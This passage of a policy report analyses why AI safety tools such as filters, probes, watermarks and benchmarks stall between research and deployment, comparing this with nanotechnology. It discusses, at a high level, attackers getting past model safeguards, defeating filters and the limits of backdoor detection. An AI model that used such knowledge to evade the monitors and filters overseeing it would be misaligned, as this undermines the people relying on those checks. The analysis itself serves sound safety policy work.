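The percentages are rough. The researchers used an AI model, o3-mini, to help sort the papers by title and abstract, and searched for keywords to find the high-stakes subjects. A paper on a filter used in a product might contain none of those keywords. The study also counts publications, and companies increasingly keep their findings private, so it is much better evidence of what outsiders can learn from published work than of what companies do.

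*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 developers who build products on existing models, a survey of 86 more, and an analysis of 874 reported incidents. The developers knew a good deal about what could go wrong but often did little about it when choosing a model. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 described testing for failures, but only 5 mentioned studying information about the model beforehand and 3 examining the data behind it. Half said they relied on other companies to follow good practice.

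Developers in the survey rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that various obstacles made this work harder. Poor documentation and too few staff both averaged 4.26, gaps in technical knowledge 4.21, and lack of money and time 4.00. These scores are too close to rank with confidence, but they suggest that a grant to improve a tool would leave several of its users' problems unsolved. Somebody also has to explain what the tool does, when to use it and how to tell whether it is working.

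The sample was small and probably not typical. The researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, but only 13 attended an interview, and five more participants came from the researchers' own contacts. Interviewees may also have done things they didn't mention. Most worked on general software, so the results are weak evidence about aircraft or medical devices, where the law already requires formal safety work.

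### Private money for security tools

Investors have been willing to fund tools that protect the company buying them. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, a start-up that tested and protected AI models, in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, CrowdStrike bought Pangea and Snyk bought Invariant Labs. F5 agreed to pay $180 million for another firm, CalypsoAI, which is 18 times CAISI's annual appropriation.

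These companies sell software that scans model files for malicious code, attacks a customer's chatbot to find its weaknesses, or filters the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Most of it works from outside the model, so a business can use it with a model it rents. Some of the firms grew out of universities. A Harvard professor and a former student founded Robust Intelligence, and researchers from ETH Zurich, a public university in Switzerland, founded Invariant Labs. In such cases, private investors paid for the middle stages of work with academic roots. GAO's participants said this happened too rarely in nanotechnology.

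The purchases show that established security companies expected to sell these tools, but not that the tools work well. An acquirer may mainly want the staff, or may want to offer an AI product before its competitors do. Customers are also more likely to pay for protection against harms that would fall on them. A bank will pay to stop a chatbot from leaking its customers' records, because the bank would bear the cost of a leak. It has much less reason to pay for a detector of biological weapons research, which would mostly protect people who are not its customers.

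### Who can obtain the tools

The techniques that reached products are not equally available to everyone:

| Technique | From first paper to product | Who paid for the later stages | What others can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 2017 to 2022 | OpenAI and its investors | The method, which is now standard |
| Constitutional Classifiers | January to May 2025 | Anthropic, with some government testing | The published method; the filters themselves protect only Anthropic's models |
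| Gemini probes | 2016 to about 2025 | Google | The published designs |
| Text watermarks | 2023 to 2024 | Google | The code |
| Descriptions of internal activity | In use before publication in 2026 | Anthropic | Training code, and trained versions for some open models |
| Security filters and scanners | Varies | Venture capital and security companies | The products, for a fee |

The supplier of a rented model chooses which harms its built-in protection covers. Anthropic's filters screen for requests for help with weapons. They wouldn't catch a hospital chatbot recommending the wrong dose, so the hospital would have to buy or write an external filter. Strauss and colleagues add that companies often don't extend the safeguards in their own apps to outside developers using the same model, and that almost no published research shows how many of those developers add their own.

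A firm that runs an open model on its own computers could also use a probe. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for using their probe with vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running language models, so the engineering is no longer the main obstacle. But a probe for one model does not work on another, and training a new one takes a lot of data. Reflection AI used more than a million labelled passages, and over half of the training conversations came from real deployments. Accuracy was still improving when the data ran out. A small firm has neither that much traffic nor the staff to label it, and it can't easily get another company's records because they contain private conversations.

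## Why AI safety tools stall, and how far the causes match

AI safety tools can go unused for different reasons, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A small firm may lack the traffic to train a probe, while a university team may be unable to pay engineers. Academic rewards hold tools back in both AI safety and nanotechnology. But two of the most serious obstacles for AI safety tools, restricted access to models and the speed at which developers replace those models, had no close equivalent in nanotechnology.

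### The cost of scaling up

Participants at GAO's forum said it costs a lot to bring a nanotechnology invention to the prototype stage, and even more to build up manufacturing. GAO wrote that these costs can shut out small and medium-sized companies with good inventions. One participant thought American manufacturers lacked an "industrial commons", roughly the suppliers and skills that a whole sector shares. If cost is the real obstacle, shared plants and grants for prototypes should help.

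A safety filter needs no factory, and copying it is nearly free. Most of the cost comes from running it, connecting it to a product and retesting it when the model changes. Suppose a supplier replaces its model four times a year, and four engineers spend six weeks retesting the filter each time. At $350,000 a year per engineer, the figure IFP used for government technical staff, each round costs about $160,000 and a year of retesting about $650,000. Ten years of retesting would cost about $6.5 million, while a single chip-making machine can cost over $100 million.

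The money is therefore small by industrial standards, but unlike a factory, where the owner pays much of the cost at the start, a filter is an ongoing expense. Someone has to pay salaries for as long as anyone relies on it. If 50 downstream developers each retested the same filter, they would together spend about $32 million a year, much of it on the same tests.

Integration probably costs most where the equipment is old. Thapa and colleagues note that a monitor in a power station or hospital may have to work with ageing control systems, separated networks and AI components that only the vendor can inspect. Many of the tools for this kind of monitoring are still prototypes or adapted from ordinary office software. A funder who thinks cost is why safety tools stall should therefore pay for integration and long-term maintenance, because funding another prototype would leave most of the cost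 uncovered.

### Weak demand

Weak demand explains little of the gap between research and use for the nanotechnology products that GAO described, because carmakers wanted better batteries and hospitals wanted better drugs. But weak demand was a problem for nanotechnology safety tests until the law required safety data.

AI safety tools resemble those tests. Regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand for independent checks on AI systems, according to *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Partnership also reports in *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* that 52 per cent of people at one of its workshops named low demand among the biggest gaps. Many of them probably sell or study assurance, so the figure reflects suppliers' frustration more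 than buyers' views.

Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports a similar view among people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation, particularly liability rules.

Some demand already exists. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. But much of what they sell is advice or auditing, and independent firms are a fairly small part of the market. The wave of security acquisitions in 2024 and 2025 also showed that businesses will pay for tools that protect them.

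Insurance could eventually help, because insurers can charge less to customers that test their systems. Partnership on AI doubts this will work soon, because insurers need reliable assurance before they can price the risk, and insurance mainly covers harms that somebody is legally liable for. If weak demand is the main cause, grants to toolmakers will produce more unused tools, and the remedy is to require buyers to use the tools or reward them for doing so.

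### Access to models and usage data

A nanotechnology laboratory can usually buy or make the material it wants to test, but nobody outside a leading AI company can make that company's model.

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access also lets the tester retrain the model and see its internal activity, which is needed to build a probe. A university team with black-box access can build an external filter but not a probe.

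*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outside testers often had only black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to work. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing after the public release is a poor substitute because the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave a tester with too little data.

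AI companies decide who gets deeper access to their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives CAISI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo as examples of testers that have had it, but describes access to model internals, source code and training data as highly limited. Limited access therefore affects a typical university group much more than a government institute.

Records of how people use AI are even harder to obtain. Thapa and colleagues list full model access and large labelled datasets among the requirements that make a promising defence hard to deploy. Funding can pay for labelling, but outsiders also need permission to see users' conversations. If access is the main obstacle, the remedy is a right to use models and data under suitable safeguards.

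### Academic rewards

This cause has the closest match in nanotechnology. It slowed the validation of nanomaterial tests, and some of GAO's participants wanted universities to reward researchers for moving inventions into industry.

Chu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the poor condition of AI safety benchmarks. Neither peer review nor citation counts reflect whether other people can maintain the code. Grants are short, and benchmarks depend on software that changes often. Of the 27 benchmarks with public code, 21 used OpenAI's programming library, and six of these either had no stated library version or mixed commands from incompatible versions. The two researchers who tested the code repaired it in different ways, so two teams' scores on nominally the same benchmark may not be comparable.

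Promotion rules are only part of the explanation. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Four had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to, yet only one of those four worked at a university at the time. One of the four had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he could not find out whether anybody used it. Another, who worked on mental health, said an update would need new data that was hard to get. The fifth estimated an expiry date for each dataset and treated replacement as a regular cost.

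The accounts of five people, found mostly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common this is. They do suggest that letting developers know who uses their work and what goes wrong would be a cheap improvement.

The problem also extends well beyond AI safety. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) finds few academic incentives to maintain research software of any kind. Participants at a meeting of researchers whose software the National Science Foundation funds recommended that the agency value software as it does papers, track its adoption and consider the results when awarding further grants (*2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC*, 2025). They also wanted colleagues to stop seeing a maintenance grant as the "end of funding". These changes would cost little, but projects could easily meet an adoption target based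 on downloads without gaining any new users.

### Models that change faster than tools

A new AI model can make a safety tool out of date before anyone has finished validating the tool. Stable nanomaterials rarely cause this problem.

The UK government considered certifying the processes that assurance firms use, but decided that the market was not ready. Best practice is still unsettled, and a certificate makes it harder for a firm to update its methods. The government also cited a 2021 survey which found that security certification for computer products took an average of six months to a year. If certifying an AI filter took that long, the supplier might withdraw the model before the certificate was issued.

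Tests also become less useful over time. Benchmark developers told Li and colleagues that models learn published questions from their training data, and that a test can no longer distinguish good models from bad ones once every model scores near the top. One developer said that a question is valid only until its author shares it with somebody.

In critical infrastructure, attackers using AI move faster than the people who have to respond. A power company's staff, for example, must validate, approve and escalate decisions. Thapa and colleagues call this difference in speed a "tempo gap". A monitor that raises an alarm in a second is of limited use if it takes an hour for anyone to get authority to act.

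If speed is the main cause, a larger grant for a single trial will not help. Funders would need to pay permanent teams that can retest a tool in days, keep some test questions secret, and agree on when to retire a test. Li and colleagues suggest retiring or revising a test when most scores are close to the maximum, when the meaning of the harm has changed, or when the questions no longer resemble real use.

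### The case for a true counterpart

These causes bear on whether AI safety has a real equivalent of nanotechnology's gap between research and use. One position is that it does. *Assuring growth* (2024), by the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, came close to saying so. It found that most AI assurance technologies still needed research and development money before they could operate at scale. Thapa and colleagues give the most detailed account of the gap in AI safety, but they describe it as a mismatch between research and practice and do not compare it with nanotechnology.

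The argument is that governments fund papers and leading AI companies fund safeguards for their own products, but nobody has a clear duty to adapt a published method for a hospital, a bank or a power grid. Promising work therefore stops at about the same point as in GAO's figure. Nanotechnology's safety tests stalled because nobody regularly funded their validation, and Inspect Evals had to seek donations for its upkeep.

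None of this evidence measures a shortage. Thapa and colleagues warn that their evidence shows which problems the literature covers, not how common they are. Most of the problems they describe, such as vendor secrecy and short testing windows, are operating conditions that a grant would not change. Inspect Evals already had users when its funding ran short, so it is evidence of underfunded maintenance rather than of a gap before adoption. The position is most convincing for downstream developers, who cannot rely on a leading company's safeguards to cover their particular risks.

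### A Valley of Death without a Missing Middle

GAO distinguishes between developing a product and developing a process for making it. A company that has built one good battery still has to learn how to make a million, but a company that has built one good software filter can simply copy it. This distinction easily leads to the view that AI safety needs trials and engineering but nothing like pilot plants, so filling its gap should cost far less than filling nanotechnology's. Nobody seems to have argued this in print.

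One objection is that some safety tools, such as chips and data centres designed to prevent model theft, are physical and face ordinary manufacturing problems.

The other objection applies to software. A probe works on only one model, so its makers have to build a new probe for each model release. A team that can make one good probe may not be able to make another every three months at a predictable cost and quality. Manufacturing readiness levels describe this kind of problem. Anthropic's method of generating training conversations for its filters works like a small production line.

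The position is therefore nearly right for evaluation software such as Inspect, which can test many models with little change, but weaker for monitors that depend on a particular model's internals.

### The case that companies fill the gap

The companies with the most advanced models have the user traffic, the engineers and a commercial reason to make safeguards work. They have put human feedback, filters, probes and watermarks into products largely at their own expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that nearly all leading models now undergo adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so it learns to resist them.

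Companies may also be further ahead than the published record suggests. Interviewees with industry experience told Li and colleagues that they checked the safety of their systems with internal tests rather than published benchmarks, and kept revising those tests in response to simulated attacks, user logs and complaints. If this is typical, abandoning an academic benchmark does little harm, because the people who decide whether to release a model were not using it.

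The full claim, that public funders can leave the middle stages to companies, comes up mainly as an objection and appears to have no prominent defence. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) replies that companies fix the failures that hurt their sales, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad answers. They have less reason to pay for protection against attacks by foreign governments, or against accidents involving several companies' AI agents, where it is unclear who would be liable.

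Outsiders also can't check or use private tools. A regulator can't tell whether an internal test is strict, and a hospital can't run the test itself. The position is largely right about the leading developers' own products and the harms they choose to address, but it offers little reassurance to anyone else.

### The case that the science comes first

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that the real shortage comes earlier, in the science engineers need before they can finish a tool. Its report *We have no science of safe AI* describes safe AI as an unsolved scientific problem. It says human feedback, capability tests and interpretability research are useful but cannot give strong assurance, partly because current methods often suppress a dangerous ability without removing it.

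Other evidence supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still got past safeguards at a high rate and that developers had made slow progress on worst-case performance. Interpretability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) had seen little use in products, although Anthropic has since begun to base some production monitors on interpretability tools. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that developers can test a general-purpose model only imperfectly and cannot guarantee that it is trustworthy. TrojAI's detectors failed on large models for scientific reasons.

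Even experts can disagree about what counts as harm. Li and colleagues interviewed a mental health researcher who found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful, despite training sessions and several rounds of marking. Such disagreement limits how far engineers can reduce a filter's error rate.

The best reply is that a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be worth deploying. Fairly ordinary engineering turned Anthropic's unusable prototype filter into a product. Engineering also uncovers scientific problems, such as the failure of Google DeepMind's early probes on long prompts.

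The position holds better for some tools and jobs than for others. Filters for known harms and software for running tests are ready for engineering funding, but backdoor detection in large models and methods that promise a guarantee are not. A funder who treats them all alike will waste money on premature engineering or on unneeded research.

### The proposed consortium and a NIST foundation

Kraprayoon's June 2025 memo proposes a consortium led by DARPA and NSF, with AI companies and universities as partners. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems and give them early access to the results. The companies would keep full commercial rights, and the government could use the results for its own purposes.

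The agencies would pay through prizes, small and fast grants, and flexible contracts that avoid some of the usual procurement rules. For technologies with clear technical targets, the memo suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone makes one that meets a set standard. It presents these as a way across the "valley of death".

This is the only proposal here that deals with money, access and demand together. It could start without new funds if agencies moved 5 to 10 per cent of their AI research budgets to security and assurance. NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research, so its share would be $40 million to $80 million. That would be a large addition to the $80 million to $120 million that probably went to trustworthy AI.

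It could also miss the middle stages altogether. The memo's priorities include how new abilities emerge in AI models and how AI agents behave together, and much of this is early research. Fast grants help projects start, but they don't pay anybody to maintain the results. Companies could join and offer only older models. Hospitals and other downstream developers are not among the listed partners, so the consortium might mostly help the firms that need it least. A market commitment would work better for a secure data centre, whose specification can stay fixed for years, than for a filter that has to keep up with new attacks.

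Kraprayoon also mentions a proposed NIST foundation as a possible channel for grants. Such a foundation can collect private donations to support an agency's work, and could in principle pay maintainers for longer than an annual budget allows. But Kraprayoon would use it for fundamental research, which already gets most of the public money. The most likely large donors are AI companies, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests their models. The foundation would need strict rules to keep donors from influencing the tests.

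### Shared facilities and government purchasing

A shared test facility can reduce the cost of trials, especially when many developers would otherwise repeat the same one. Thapa and colleagues want test sites that include old control equipment, vendors' AI components and the procedures real operators follow, so that researchers learn early whether a defence would work in a power station.

Britain is trying a related approach. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, describes a national consortium in which UK AISI and the National Physical Laboratory lead the measurement work, with a new AI Centre for Measurement. techUK will connect companies that build assurance tools with those that deploy AI, which could give toolmakers the feedback that benchmark developers lacked.

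A facility fails if it lacks current models and realistic traffic, because it can then only repeat what a university could have done alone. It can also look successful because many organisations join, as Manufacturing USA did, even if nobody finds out which tools those organisations went on to use.

Government purchasing creates demand directly. GAO's participants noted that defence funding for nanotechnology can extend to commercialisation, and the Pentagon has paid to adapt several AI testing tools. In *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, techUK reports that British defence and security bodies want assurance because mistakes could be very serious and they need to check suppliers' claims. Confusion about what is on offer and barriers to sharing information limit demand, and a lack of long-term funding limits supply.

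A tool may become useful to only one customer. A monitor for a classified drone may not help a bank, and its funding can end when one office changes its priorities. If purchasing rules required every government department to ask for the same evidence of testing, a toolmaker could sell to all of them and depend less on any one of them.

### Guaranteed access for researchers

A right of access would address a cause that money can't, but its effect would depend heavily on its wording. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the standards in the code. On their reading, black-box access with minimal information meets the lowest standard, termed "best practice" in the code. A company could therefore comply without letting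 outside testers build or test a probe.

Deeper access creates security risks and takes up the time of company staff, who have to supervise the work. A tester who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with legal agreements, temporary accounts and systems that let a tester analyse a model without holding a copy. Some of the most private methods are still too slow or awkward for large models.

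Even full access to a model does not include its users' conversations. Guaranteeing access only to models would therefore help people who test for dangerous abilities much more than someone building a filter for a hospital. If companies can also choose which researchers qualify, they may prefer established evaluators to an unknown university team.

### Legal duties to test

A legal duty is the strongest remedy for weak demand because it gives a company a reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. If the duty applies to every company, it also reduces the risk of losing customers to a less careful rival, which was one of OpenAI's worries about its text watermark.

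The EU's AI Act was due to create many such buyers in August 2026. It lists eight categories of high-risk use and requires risk management, data governance and human oversight for the systems in them. But Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the law is expected to take full effect. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI was not delayed and has applied since August 2026.

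*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes the relief of banks, which would have been among the buyers. Their relief suggests that they expected the duty to take time and money, and some of that money would have gone to toolmakers. A start-up that had planned for the original date now has to survive another 16 months without those customers.

The delay could still be useful. Europe's chemicals law required safety data on nanomaterials before many of the tests were ready. Technical standards for AI are also incomplete, and a postponement gives people time to finish them, but only helps if someone does the work. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only gained time, and that the rules for high-risk systems are excessive in any case.

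A duty can also create demand for bad tools. The UK government cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. A company that only has to show it ran a test will tend to choose the cheapest one, so the law has to set a minimum standard for the test.

Finally, the EU's high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI, so they would create buyers for tests of systems such as credit scoring, but few for a detector of requests about biological weapons.

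### Which causes match

The marks below compare AI safety tools with the nanotechnology products discussed at GAO's forum. Demand for AI safety tools is more like demand for nanotechnology's safety tests than demand for its products.

| Cause | In nanotechnology | In AI safety | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of scaling up | Factories, equipment and clinical trials | Salaries for integration and repeated retesting; copying is nearly free | Partly matching |
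| Weak demand | Minor for products; serious for safety tests until the law required data | Serious where the benefits go to people other than the buyer | Partly matching |
| Access to models and usage data | Laboratories could usually buy or make the material | Companies control both | Not matching |
| Academic rewards | Papers count for more than validation or technology transfer | Papers count for more than maintenance | Matching |
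| Models that change faster than tools | Most materials stay the same for years | Developers replace models within months | Not matching |
| Immature science | Some materials were too hard to make or measure | Some methods fail on large models or against determined attackers | Matching |
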